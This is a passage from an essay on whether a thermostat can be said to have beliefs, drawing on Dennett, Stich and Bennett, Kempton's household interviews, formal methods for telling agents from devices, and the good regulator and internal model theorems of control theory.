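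The reply doesn't apply to the thermostat. A room can get cold because of an open window, a hard frost or a missing door, but each affects the thermostat only by cooling one metal strip, which always closes the same contact. A Martian who tracked every atom in the strip but never noticed the two switching temperatures would have missed a pattern too. But the Martian could learn that pattern from the design stance, without thinking about beliefs. No equally short rule would let the Martian predict the bottle in Mrs Gardner's drive from the sounds in her kitchen.

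Dennett's thesis therefore has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form requires only that the intentional stance work. The thermostat is then a believer to a very slight degree, even if its owner is an engineer who doesn't need the stance, because a strategy can work whether or not anyone needs it. The stronger form also requires the stance to reveal a pattern that no other stance reveals, so the thermostat isn't a believer at all. Dennett's definition has the weaker form. It lets him answer Nozick quickly by saying that the stance works on people whether or not Martians use it, but the same answer would apply to thermostats. He needs the stronger form to explain what Martians would miss about people without the stance, and why engineers miss nothing comparable about thermostats.

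### What a thermostat ought to believe

To predict a system's behaviour from the intentional stance, we need to know what it ought to believe. Stephen Stich doubts that we generally do in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), written in the early 1980s. He asks whether a frog ought to believe that an insect is flying off to the right, that there is food there, or only that a certain flick of its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth. If flies of this species give frogs indigestion, he asks whether the frog ought to believe that too. Stich thinks we hardly know what such questions mean. He doesn't think we can answer them by appealing to evolution either, because natural selection sometimes favours false beliefs. An animal that becomes ill once and then treats all similar foods as poisonous will be wrong about most of them, but it may live longer.

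We can more easily say what a thermostat ought to believe because its makers decided what it should respond to. But if we rely on their decisions, we have consulted the design before ascribing the belief.

Stich's main objection concerns mistakes. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little, Stich concludes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. An ideally rational agent would be good at sums, so we couldn't describe the boy this way if we applied the ideal strictly. Dennett could begin with an ideal agent and then allow for particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning. Stich prefers this to insisting on the ideal, but sees no need to begin with one. In his view, we compare other people with ourselves, and we understand the boy's mistake easily because we make similar ones.

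In the earlier case, the thermostat's strip reads two degrees high in a room at 18°C, and the furnace is off. By Dennett's rule, the thermostat should believe that the room is too cold, because it is in the room and the room's temperature is relevant to its goal. We would therefore wrongly expect the furnace to be on. We can correct the prediction by ascribing a false belief. Dennett allows this, but he says that any false belief needs a special history to account for it. Here, the strip bends too far, and we can discover that only by comparing the thermostat with a thermometer or looking inside it. Ascribing a false belief may be a convenient way to record the fault, but it doesn't help us predict it.

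Stich also doubts that being predictable is enough for having beliefs. Dennett had conceded that our ideas about who has beliefs would be upset if some "people" turned out to be organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich asks why they should be, since we could predict the puppets from the intentional stance exactly as well as before. If we would still deny that the puppets believed anything, then what goes on inside a system matters as well as how well we can predict it. In that case, a thermostat might have no beliefs even if its behaviour were far more varied.

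### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett first set out his condition in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976). He meant it for animals, but it also gives a clear result for thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he recommends it to Dennett as a way to avoid "skidding down to where the thermostats are".

Chemical explanations of behaviour go deeper than explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, and can in theory be more precise. Bennett therefore asks why we should ever explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, and considers four answers. One is that some human movements have no chemical explanation, which he says nobody believes today. Another is that we often don't know the chemical explanation and have to make do with beliefs and desires. A third is that we need no justification, because we are free to look at an animal however we choose. Bennett thinks much of Dennett's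 writing sounds like this third answer, and that it lets thermostats count as having beliefs and "makes some people's blood boil". His own answer is that beliefs and desires can unify behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common.

An animal looking for food may run, climb, dig, swim, leap or keep quiet in response to various sights, smells and sounds. No single physiological account is likely to cover all of this behaviour and nothing else. But on each occasion the animal does what it thinks will get it food. Someone who understands this can predict that it will go after the next rabbit, even if they can't predict how.

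Bennett's unity condition has two parts. First, a single account must cover some class of the system's inputs and outputs by saying that the system acts, each time, because it thinks this is the way to achieve one kind of goal. Second, no single mechanistic generalisation may cover that same class. Bennett defines a mechanistic generalisation as one that links a single sensory kind of input with a single motor kind of output, such as "this animal brings its tentacles to its mouth whenever it detects a particular chemical in the water". Inputs or outputs of one kind may vary in a few respects, such as the direction of a movement. But "evidence that there is food nearby" is not a sensory kind, because a smell and a sound can both be evidence of food.

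Bennett's thermostat closes its switch at 66°F and opens it at 70°F (about 19°C and 21°C). Its only inputs are temperatures, and its only outputs are movements of that switch. This description covers the same behaviour as saying that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68°F, but it doesn't mention a goal. We can also explain why it is true without mentioning beliefs or desires. Bennett concludes that the account in terms of beliefs is false, though it may be stimulating for philosophers. The condition can be met to different degrees, and he would call some ascriptions "permissible but not very good", but the thermostat doesn't meet it at all because it has only one mechanism.

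Unlike the test that excluded the lectern, this one gives the same result whoever makes the predictions. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought Bennett had implied that an animal could stop counting as having beliefs when somebody discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett answers that the result depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it. So the arrival of the Martians wouldn't change whether we have beliefs, and a thermostat doesn't gain beliefs because its owner has never heard of bimetallic strips.

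Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature might catch flies on purpose even if it had only one way of catching them. Bennett agrees, provided that many kinds of clue set off that one movement. If there is only one kind of clue, he sees no strong intuition that the creature is pursuing a goal in the light of its beliefs. The thermostat has only one kind of clue and one kind of movement. Dennett has come close to accepting the condition. Bennett quotes him as writing in 1988 that confirming a much too simple mechanical explanation "really does disconfirm the fancy intentional level account".

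Bennett's argument is weaker when it goes from saying that the beliefs are unnecessary to saying that the thermostat doesn't have them. If I have told you that a room is at 20°C, I add nothing by saying that it is at 68°F, but what I say is still true. Bennett would answer that belief and desire are different, because he thinks these concepts "are nothing if they are not explanatory". McCarthy would probably find that too strict, since he thought even Dennett's requirements were too strict. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, he suspects that Dennett asks for unnecessarily complete sets of beliefs and goals in order to convince behaviourists.

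### The same beliefs in different thermostats

McCarthy offers a stronger reply when he remarks that we can ascribe the same beliefs to all thermostats, although they measure temperature in different ways. Some use a bimetallic strip, others a gas that expands as it warms, and others an electronic sensor. Even if each thermostat has a single mechanism, they don't all share the same one. "It believes the room is too cold" applies to all of them, so perhaps the belief does unify things that are physically different.

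This unity is not an accident, and an accidental unity would explain nothing. Bennett imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. This gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he comes across. We do have reason to expect the next thermostat to behave like the others, because manufacturers design them all to keep rooms near a chosen temperature.

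However, the plain rule covers all these thermostats too. "On at 19°C, off at 21°C" applies whether the thermostat uses brass, gas or electronics. For thermostats with other settings, the more general rule is that each acts to reduce the difference between the temperature it measures and the temperature on its dial. Dennett makes a similar point about spark plugs, which come in many forms that fit the same socket and do the same job. To understand what a spark plug is, we need a description that leaves out the materials, but it doesn't have to include beliefs. The variety among thermostats is a reason to prefer the design stance to the physical stance, but not to go on to the intentional stance.

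Besides, different thermostats use different methods, whereas each of Bennett's animals can use several. An animal that loses a rabbit's scent may look for its tracks, but if the strip in my thermostat sticks, the thermostat can't switch to the electronic sensor in my neighbour's. Knowing what thermostats have in common helps me predict my neighbour's from mine, but it never helps me predict that mine will find another way to warm the room. Unity across a class therefore can't replace unity within one device. Only the people who design thermostats pursue warm rooms by many different methods, and we already accept that people have beliefs.

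### What householders think the dial does

Even if engineers and philosophers don't need to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, other people may find it useful. McCarthy says in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* that what people know about a thermostat is often best expressed in terms of beliefs and goals, though repairers use the design and physical stances. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986) investigated what people think a thermostat does. He used exploratory interviews about energy with 30 Michigan households and eight more detailed interviews about comfort and thermostats with 12 people. He also had two years of automatic hourly records of thermostat settings from 26 New Jersey townhouses, whose residents he had not interviewed.

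Kempton found two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it even. Some people said things such as that the thermostat was "feeling it is too cold", and Kempton concluded that they thought of it as a little person with a switch. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, as a tap controls water.

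A well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, gave the clearest account of the valve theory. He compared the thermostat to a car's accelerator. If he was cold, he might turn it up high to get a lot of hot air quickly and then turn it down, although he had a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that this was sinful. But the furnace runs at a constant rate. A room takes just as long to warm from 15°C to 20°C with the dial at 30°C as with the dial at 21°C, but at the higher setting the furnace keeps heating past 21°C. Bill also thought a house stayed at an even temperature because somebody had found the setting at which the heat coming in equalled the heat escaping, so he couldn't explain why his parents' furnace went on and off by itself during the night. He came up with a partial feedback theory during the interview, but told Kempton seven months later that he had forgotten it.

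Bill was not unusual. Two of the 12 people gave the valve theory in full, and at least three more gave part of it. Kempton also cites a survey of 38 new houses in Wales, in which 62% of residents said that a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. In a third study, 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, imagined coming into a cold house and wanting it warm as quickly as possible. Between 24% and 46% would have set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand. From these small studies, Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. In one of the New Jersey houses, somebody adjusted the thermostat at least hourly whenever anyone seemed to be awake, and the settings ranged from 16°C to 29°C over the two years. Kempton suspected a valve theory,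 but admitted that the household may instead have disagreed about how warm the house should be. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later study of British heating systems, also found that people had distinct and inaccurate ideas of how their heating works.

The valve theory is wrong about how a thermostat works, but it is often a good guide to using one. It correctly implies that a higher setting uses more fuel, so people who hold it have a reason to turn the heating down at night. One person told Kempton that her husband thought this saved nothing, because the furnace would have to warm everything up again in the morning. He was applying the feedback theory but overlooked that a cooler house loses less heat. Even turning the dial up too high can make sense for someone who has just come in from the cold, because the walls and furniture are still cold when the air reaches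 the right temperature.

Kempton's interviews give some support to Dennett's claim about the crutch. People who imagine a little person watching the temperature will expect the furnace to stop by itself when the room is warm enough, while people who imagine a tap will not. The tap is a plain, belief-free description of the device, and it leads to worse predictions about the furnace. So householders can learn something from talking about beliefs that they would not learn from the plain description they actually have.

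But the little person's beliefs are only part of the feedback theory. If the little person had a valve instead of a switch, someone who wanted the room warm in a hurry might well be right to turn the dial up, because the little person might open the valve further. We can rule this out for Bill's furnace only if we know that it has a switch, which is a fact about its design. A farmer in Michigan gave Kempton almost the whole theory without mentioning any beliefs. Once the house is warm enough, "she'll kick off automatically", and after that she'll go on and off to keep it at that temperature. Apart from the "she", this is the plain rule, and understanding it takes no mechanical aptitude. Kempton didn't compare people who had learned the rule with people who thought in terms of beliefs, so his study doesn't show which helps more. It does suggest that belief talk is most useful to people who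 would otherwise treat the thermostat as a tap. By Bennett's reckoning, their reason for ascribing beliefs is that they don't know how the device works, and they would lose that reason as soon as the farmer explained it to them.

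## Calculating whether a controller is better described as an agent

Unlike McCarthy's rule of economy, Bennett's unity condition compares ascribing beliefs with a plainer description, but it doesn't specify how much better one description has to be. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) offer a way to calculate this in *Agents and Devices*. They score how well a plain rule and a goal each predict the same behaviour, then convert the two scores into a probability that the system is an agent.

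### An average over rules and an average over goals

The method treats a system as a box that receives an input and returns an output at each step. For a thermostat, the inputs are temperatures and the outputs are switch positions. A device description is a rule that maps the inputs and outputs so far directly to the next output. Orseau and colleagues associate it with Dennett's physical stance and leave out the design stance. But such a rule needn't mention brass or steel, so it is closer to "on at 19°C, off at 21°C" than to a physical description.

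An agent description has three parts. A utility function represents the goal by scoring each possible course of events. A model of the environment represents any beliefs the agent has by giving the probability of each input after each action. The last part is an error rate, since real agents don't always choose the best action. We can use these three parts to calculate what the agent will probably do.

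An observer doesn't know beforehand which rule or goal to try, so the method tries every one on a list and averages their predictions. The device mixture, M_d, is the weighted average for the rules, and the agent mixture, M_g, is the weighted average for the goals. Orseau and colleagues give each mixture a prior probability of one half and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | y, x) = ½ M_g(y | x) / [½ M_d(y | x) + ½ M_g(y | x)]

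Here x is the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of outputs. M_g(y | x) is the probability that the agent mixture gave to those outputs, given those inputs, and M_d(y | x) is the same for the device mixture. The denominator is the total probability of the outputs, assuming the system is either an agent or a device on the lists. The halves cancel, so only the ratio of the two mixtures matters. If the agent mixture gave the outputs a probability of 1 in 100 and the device mixture gave them 1 in 1,000, the probability that the system is an agent is 10/11, or about 91%.

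Someone still has to choose the weights inside each mixture. In the most general version, a description that takes ℓ bits to write in some programming language gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

### Balloons in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The triangle had no program of its own. They chose its path and then calculated whether the path looked more like that of an agent or a device.

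A device in this world responds to the kind of cell in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and the direction of its last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4^24 (more than 10^14) deterministic rules. The device mixture covers them all by learning about each situation separately. The first time a situation comes up, the mixture gives every move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes left, the mixture gives left a probability of 2/5 the next time the situation comes up, and 1/2 the time after that if the triangle goes left again.

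The agent mixture includes only four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, it uses the map to compute the best moves from every position, then averages over all possible error rates.

Each score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigned to the path. Lower scores are better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds in favor of the lower-scoring mixture by about 2.7.

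| Path | Device score | Agent score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | About 4 in a billion |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 99.999% |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | Under 1 in 10 million |
| Towards one balloon, then back to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Almost 100% |
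| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

According to Orseau and colleagues, the clumsy route to the blue balloon is classified as an agent's because the balloon is hard enough to reach that the detours don't change the result. The random path shows a limit of the method. Assigning a probability of 1/4 to each of the 100 moves would score 138.6, so both mixtures did worse than random guessing. The 92% probability of a device means only that the device mixture predicted the path slightly better than the agent mixture did.

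The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only because of a change in the assumptions about how agents behave. With the ordinary agent mixture, its path scored 92.14, far worse than the device mixture's 64.49, so it would almost certainly have been a device. Allowing for agents that switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, lowered the agent score for the same path to 30.30. The result for the wall-following path depends on similar assumptions. One might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't on the list of four.

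These experiments also test goals much more than beliefs. The agent mixture always uses the true map, so it cannot describe a triangle that heads the wrong way because of a false belief about a balloon's location.

### The thermostat on a knife edge

Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat as an example, though they didn't run the calculation on one. A falling stone is easy to classify as a non-agent, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newtonian physics predicts that directly. A thermostat is "on the knife edge" because the rule "if temperature is below the command, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "make sure the temperature is close to the command".

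We can make this more precise with a calculation that uses invented figures. Suppose our language can name 32 temperatures, from 0°C to 31°C, so naming one takes 5 bits, and a choice between two options takes 1 bit.

- The device description is "on at 19°C, off at 21°C". The temperatures take 10 bits and the switch positions take 2, which makes 12.
- The agent description is "keep the room between 19°C and 21°C, and switch as seldom as possible, given that closing the switch warms the room". The temperatures take 10 bits, the reluctance to switch takes 1, and the belief about what closing the switch does takes 1, which also makes 12.

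Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, even in the dead band, because an agent that is reluctant to switch will let the room drift to the edge of the range before it acts. If each mixture contains only this one description, the probability of an agent is

2^−12 / (2^−12 + 2^−12) = 1/2.

The result depends heavily on the language. We could have let "off at 21°C" follow automatically from "on at 19°C", since the switch has only two positions. The device description would then take 11 bits, and the probability of an agent would be 1/3. We also haven't counted the work of finding which actions will achieve the goal, and this omission favors the agent description. Orseau and colleagues notice this problem in one version of their method, where it could make everything look like an agent, and suggest counting the length of the goal twice. The thermostat's goal takes 11 of the agent description's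 12 bits, so counting it twice would bring the description to 23 bits and lower the probability of an agent to about 1 in 2,000.

Even ten years of records wouldn't change the probability that the thermostat is an agent, because both descriptions predict the same switch movements. In the grid world, a longer path usually favours one mixture over the other, and the evidence eventually matters more than the weights we started with. If we had first assumed that only 1% of systems were agents, the answer for the thermostat would be 1% instead of one half. Shoham's light switch would also be a borderline case, since a very short rule and a very short goal predict it equally well.

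Now suppose the controller has several yes-or-no sensors, for things like open windows, sunshine and people in the room, and can do more than switch on the heating. If a device description has to list an action for every combination of readings, each new sensor doubles the list. The agent description can keep the same goal. Besides the thermostat's 12 bits, it needs only a few more, say 3, for each sensor and action, to record how that sensor or action relates to the temperature.

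| Controller | Device description | Agent description | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thermostat | 12 bits | 12 bits | 1/2 |
| 4 sensors, 4 actions | 16 × 2 = 32 bits | 12 + 24 = 36 bits | 1/17 |
| 6 sensors, 4 actions | 64 × 2 = 128 bits | 12 + 30 = 42 bits | All but 1 in 2^86 |
| 10 sensors, 8 actions | 1,024 × 3 = 3,072 bits | 12 + 54 = 66 bits | All but 1 in 2^3006 |

The agent description is slightly longer at first because it also has to include facts about the world. But it grows by only a few bits each time the list of reactions doubles, so it soon becomes much shorter than the list. This resembles a graded version of Bennett's condition, in which the goal is worth mentioning when it replaces a long list of separate reactions.

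However, the list may be an unfairly long way to describe a device. In a full programming language, the description could be a program containing the goal, the facts about the house and a planner that works out the best action. If the planner took 500 bits, the device description of the largest controller would need only 566 bits instead of 3,072. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that describing an agent as a device never adds more than a fixed length, that of an interpreter like this planner. They suggest taking a program's running time into account as well as its length, which would count against a device description that includes a planner. But a device with a goal, a model of the house and a planner inside it seems a better candidate for having beliefs than the thermostat does, so it would be strange to treat its description as evidence that it has none.

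### Two readings of the same thermostat

McGregor and colleagues leave out the weights. An ascription passes their test if the system's policy (how it responds to inputs) gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in an imagined environment. That environment represents what the system supposedly believes, so it needn't resemble the real one.

In one sensible interpretation of the thermostat, the imagined environment is a room that starts at 20°C with the heating off. In each step, the room warms by one degree if the heating is on and cools by one degree if it is off. As long as the room has never been colder than 18°C or warmer than 22°C, each step brings success with probability 3/4. If it ever leaves that range, success becomes impossible. The thermostat responds to the temperature reading from the previous step, so the room overshoots the switching temperatures by a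 degree but never leaves the range. The thermostat therefore eventually succeeds with probability 1. No policy can do better, so we may say that the thermostat believes it is in this room and wants to keep the room comfortable.

The second reading is absurd. In it, the temperatures are random numbers that the heating does not affect. Each step brings success with probability 3/4 if every earlier switch position was the one this thermostat would have chosen. After a single departure from that behaviour, no later step can bring success. The thermostat again succeeds with probability 1, so this ascription is also permissible. On this reading, the thermostat has no beliefs about rooms, but believes that success depends on behaving as it usually does.

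McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) use an examination like this in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* to prove that a system is the only best policy for some environment if and only if it is deterministic. Suppose a rival thermostat first departs from the required behaviour at the third step. By then it has had three chances to succeed, and the probability that it misses all three is 1/64. Any rival has some probability of failing in this way, so only the original thermostat is certain to succeed. The same construction works for any deterministic system, including one that does nothing.

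A system that behaves partly at random can't be the only best policy. If a thermostat has a worn contact that fails to close one time in ten, its chance of success in any environment is an average over thermostats whose contacts close and fail in fixed patterns. At least one of those must do as well as the average, and so at least as well as the worn thermostat. The worn thermostat still has permissible readings, but none of them specifies its behaviour uniquely.

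Our sensible reading doesn't uniquely specify the original thermostat either, since one with a narrower dead band would keep the imagined room in range just as well. No realistic room could uniquely specify it, because another result in the companion paper is that an environment can do so only if every temperature reading is possible at every step. A real room never drops from 20°C to 5°C in one step, so how a thermostat would respond to such a drop doesn't affect its chance of success. In this framework, the absurd reading therefore predicts the thermostat's behaviour more completely than the sensible one.

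McCarthy's demand that beliefs change reasonably doesn't exclude the absurd reading. McGregor and colleagues show that a permissible ascription stays permissible after we update it by Bayes' rule on the latest reading and action, as long as we also assume that the thermostat hasn't succeeded yet. This assumption makes sense because only the first success counts, so the thermostat's next action matters only if it hasn't already succeeded, and it should act as though it hasn't.

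McGregor and colleagues present their result as a challenge to attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour, and cite *Agents and Devices* as an example. But that method weighs descriptions as well as checking whether they fit. The examination reading has to include the thermostat's whole rule, so in our illustrative language it would take at least 12 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the examination. It could never be shorter than the device description it copies. Only a penalty on length counts against this absurd reading, because the behaviour fits it perfectly. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework can't yet be used to tell which ascriptions are better. They suspect that explaining a system by a belief that it must act exactly as it does will rarely if ever be fruitful, and that the solution may lie in limits on memory and computation.

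A preference for short descriptions may not be enough even when nobody proposes anything as odd as the examination. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't determine what an agent wants and how it plans, and that a reasonable preference for simplicity doesn't reliably pick out the true combination. A competent thermostat that wants the room at 20°C acts exactly like one that wants it at any temperature other than 20°C and always chooses the worst means. We rule out the second by assuming that thermostats are competent, which no record of their behaviour can establish.

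### What the numbers measure

Another way to exclude the examination is to restrict what a goal may be about. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. Their measure allows for any level of competence. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. A thermostat also chooses between two options, so it can't score more than 0.69 per decision, whereas a controller with eight possible actions could score up to 2.08. The measure gives a more definite meaning to Dennett's demand that a believer's behaviour be "voluminously" predictable.

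A policy scores lower when its goal is easy to reach. In a grid-world experiment, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to four, and the best policy's score fell because more ways of behaving would have done well. Similarly, a thermostat that keeps a room between 5°C and 35°C gives us little reason to think it is aiming at anything.

The score depends heavily on which goals we consider. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for goals about its own actions, so they consider goals about other things, such as the temperature of the room. Their measure also gives a system the same score for consistently defeating a goal as for consistently achieving it, though they explain how to correct this. A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. If McCarthy's imaginary thermostat is disconnected from the furnace,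 its score for the room's temperature falls to zero. McCarthy would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, so a measure of goal-directedness can miss a belief that no longer has any effect.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse that runs to some cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and doubt that we can generally tell these goals apart without defining them precisely in advance. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, use the thermostat as their main illustration. To decide whether it is an agent, we have to choose where it ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as causing its own actions, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. For example, we can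 say that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so. A working thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if its rule has to change.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and leave a formal proof for later. Their argument is most convincing for systems like the thermostat, where a one-bit difference changes the answer. If two descriptions differ by hundreds of bits, observers can disagree about many details and still reach the same conclusion. Abel and colleagues suggest, as one possible principle, choosing between descriptions by how well they predict. This would also count against ascribing a goal to the broken thermostat, since "it always sets 20°C" already predicts everything it does.

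But even if every observer agreed on the result, it would still only tell us how best to describe the thermostat. We know how the thermostat works, so a probability of one half can't mean there is a 50% chance that it contains a belief we haven't found. The formula treats "agent" and "device" as rival hypotheses whose probabilities add up to one, but McGregor and colleagues stress that the two descriptions are different explanations of the same behaviour and can both hold. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) likewise treats the beliefs and norms we attribute to a system as belonging "to the observer as much as to the agent itself".

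Dennett could use the scores to measure how far something is a believer, because on his view believing is just being predictable in this way. Searle could accept every figure and still say that the thermostat believes nothing. There is not yet an agreed definition of belief that would let measurement settle the question. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, includes precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things a mathematical answer would need.

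*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is not enough to tell whether a system is an agent. A system may have abilities that its circumstances never let it use, as when a person's body can't carry out an intended movement. Behaviour can also make a system look like an agent when it only reacts, and the paper gives the thermostat as an example. On this view, the thermostat has no internal process for evaluating alternatives, and we can find out whether a system has one only by examining how it works inside.

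## Looking inside: whether good control requires a model of the room

A mechanical thermostat contains a metal strip, a contact and a dial, none of which looks much like a belief. But according to an old argument, a controller needs a model of something to control it well, meaning something inside the controller that corresponds to the thing outside. A thermostat controls a room well, so on this argument it must contain a model of the room, and the states of that model might be its beliefs.

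### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known source for the argument that good control requires a model is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They thought it followed that a brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

Conant and Ashby judge a regulator by the entropy of its outcomes. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and it is zero if they are always the same. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold or mild, and that turning the heater on raises a room's temperature from 10°C to 20°C in cold weather and from 20°C to 30°C in mild weather. A regulator that tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the heater on produces all three temperatures, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. One that turns the heater on in cold weather and off in mild weather always produces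 20°C, with an entropy of zero.

The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. To prove it, Conant and Ashby suppose that one of the best regulators sometimes responds to cold weather in two ways, with different results. By choosing one response more often and the other less, it could make the outcomes less evenly spread and so reduce the entropy, which means it wasn't one of the best. So if a best regulator varies its response to cold weather, the variation doesn't affect the outcome, and we can simplify the regulator by keeping only one response. This leaves a rule with one action for each state, such as "on when it's cold, off when it's mild". Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

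This is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator would count as a model even if it only passed on whatever it received. A regulator that takes the same action in every state could also count. If a cellar stays at 12°C in all weather unless someone heats it, the best regulator leaves the heater off forever, and so counts as a model of the cellar. Conant and Ashby admit that some equally good regulators are not models, but dismiss them as unnecessarily complex. They also worry that one could make a claim like theirs true just by adjusting the definitions. A good regulator doesn't have to be useful, either. Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) mentions a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350°F (177°C), which is good in this sense because the temperature hardly varies.

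The theorem may not apply to room thermostats. Harwood describes a thermostat that measures changes in the temperature outside. In the comments, Richard Kennaway replies that an ordinary thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is what it controls. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it primitive, because the regulator can't respond until an error has occurred. When a cow's blood cools, its brain can make its body produce more heat, but usually the nerves in its skin detect cold air first, and the cow starts warming itself before its blood has cooled. Conant and Ashby say their theorem covers both kinds of regulation, but Kennaway disagrees because their diagram has no feedback loop.

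A regulator that measured only the weather would need a detailed model of the room, including how well the walls hold heat, how powerful the heater is and how many people and pets are inside. A thermostat needs no such model because it uses feedback, and anything that cools the room also cools the strip. Kennaway notes that we could double the power of the heater and the thermostat would work just as well.

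Wentworth describes conditions under which a regulator would have to store a model. It must make the best possible decisions, store as little information as it can, and receive some of that information before it is assigned one of many possible tasks. For example, a controller might receive a weather forecast at midnight but no instruction until morning on whether to warm the bedroom, dry the laundry or save gas. It has to keep everything in the forecast that might matter for any of these tasks. If there are enough possible tasks, the least it can store is equivalent to a probability for each possible state of the weather. A thermostat has only one task and uses each reading immediately.

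### A controller that adds up its errors

Control theory has a more demanding result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham (1976) set out in *The internal model principle of control theory*. Wonham (2018) writes in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* that a good controller contains "a model of the dynamics that generate the signals" it has to track. More exactly, if a controller responds only to errors and eventually eliminates them completely, part of it must, under some further conditions, behave like the outside source of those signals.

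Suppose a room loses 100 watts for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and we want to hold it at 20°C. The heater has to replace exactly what the room loses:

power needed = 100 × (20 − outdoor temperature).

This is 2,000 watts when it is 0°C outside and 2,500 watts at −5°C.

The obvious controller supplies heat in proportion to the error, say 400 watts for each degree below 20°C. When it is 0°C outside, the room settles at 16°C, where the heater supplies the 1,600 watts that the room loses. This controller cannot hold the room at 20°C in cold weather, because at 20°C there is no error and the heater is off. Making it respond more strongly would shrink the error but not remove it.

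Another controller keeps a running total of past errors and sets the power from that total. Each minute, it adds 10 watts for every degree the room is below 20°C, or subtracts 10 watts for every degree above. The power can stop changing only when the error is zero, so if the room settles at all, it settles at 20°C. (An engineer would normally also add some heat in proportion to the present error, to prevent long swings, but this adds nothing once the room has settled.) If the outdoor temperature then drops from 0°C to −5°C, the room cools and the total grows until the heater is supplying another 500 watts. The error is then zero again, and the power stays at 2,500 watts.

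The controller has no outdoor thermometer, but anyone who knows the room's thermal properties can work out the outdoor temperature from the controller's stored total. An on/off thermostat stores nothing comparable. The table compares all three, assuming a 4,000-watt furnace for the on/off thermostat.

| Controller | When it is 0°C outside | When it is −5°C outside | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|
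| Proportional | Room at 16°C, heater at 1,600 W | Room at 15°C, heater at 2,000 W | Nothing |
| Adds up errors | Room at 20°C, heater at 2,000 W | Room at 20°C, heater at 2,500 W | A total, which differs by 500 W |
| On/off | Room between 19°C and 21°C, furnace on about half the time | Room between 19°C and 21°C, furnace on about five-eighths of the time | Whether the switch is open or closed |

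Someone with a stopwatch could estimate the outdoor temperature from how long the on/off thermostat keeps the furnace running. But the thermostat doesn't record those times, and its switch moves between the same two positions whatever the weather.

The second controller's model is quite limited. When there is no error, its total stays constant, as a steady outdoor temperature does, and that is the only weather pattern it can match perfectly. If the outdoor temperature falls by one degree an hour, the room needs another 100 watts every hour, and the controller can supply this only if the room stays about a sixth of a degree too cold. To remove that error, it would need a second total to track the trend. Wonham himself says that the principle represents only a "primitive" kind of intelligence.

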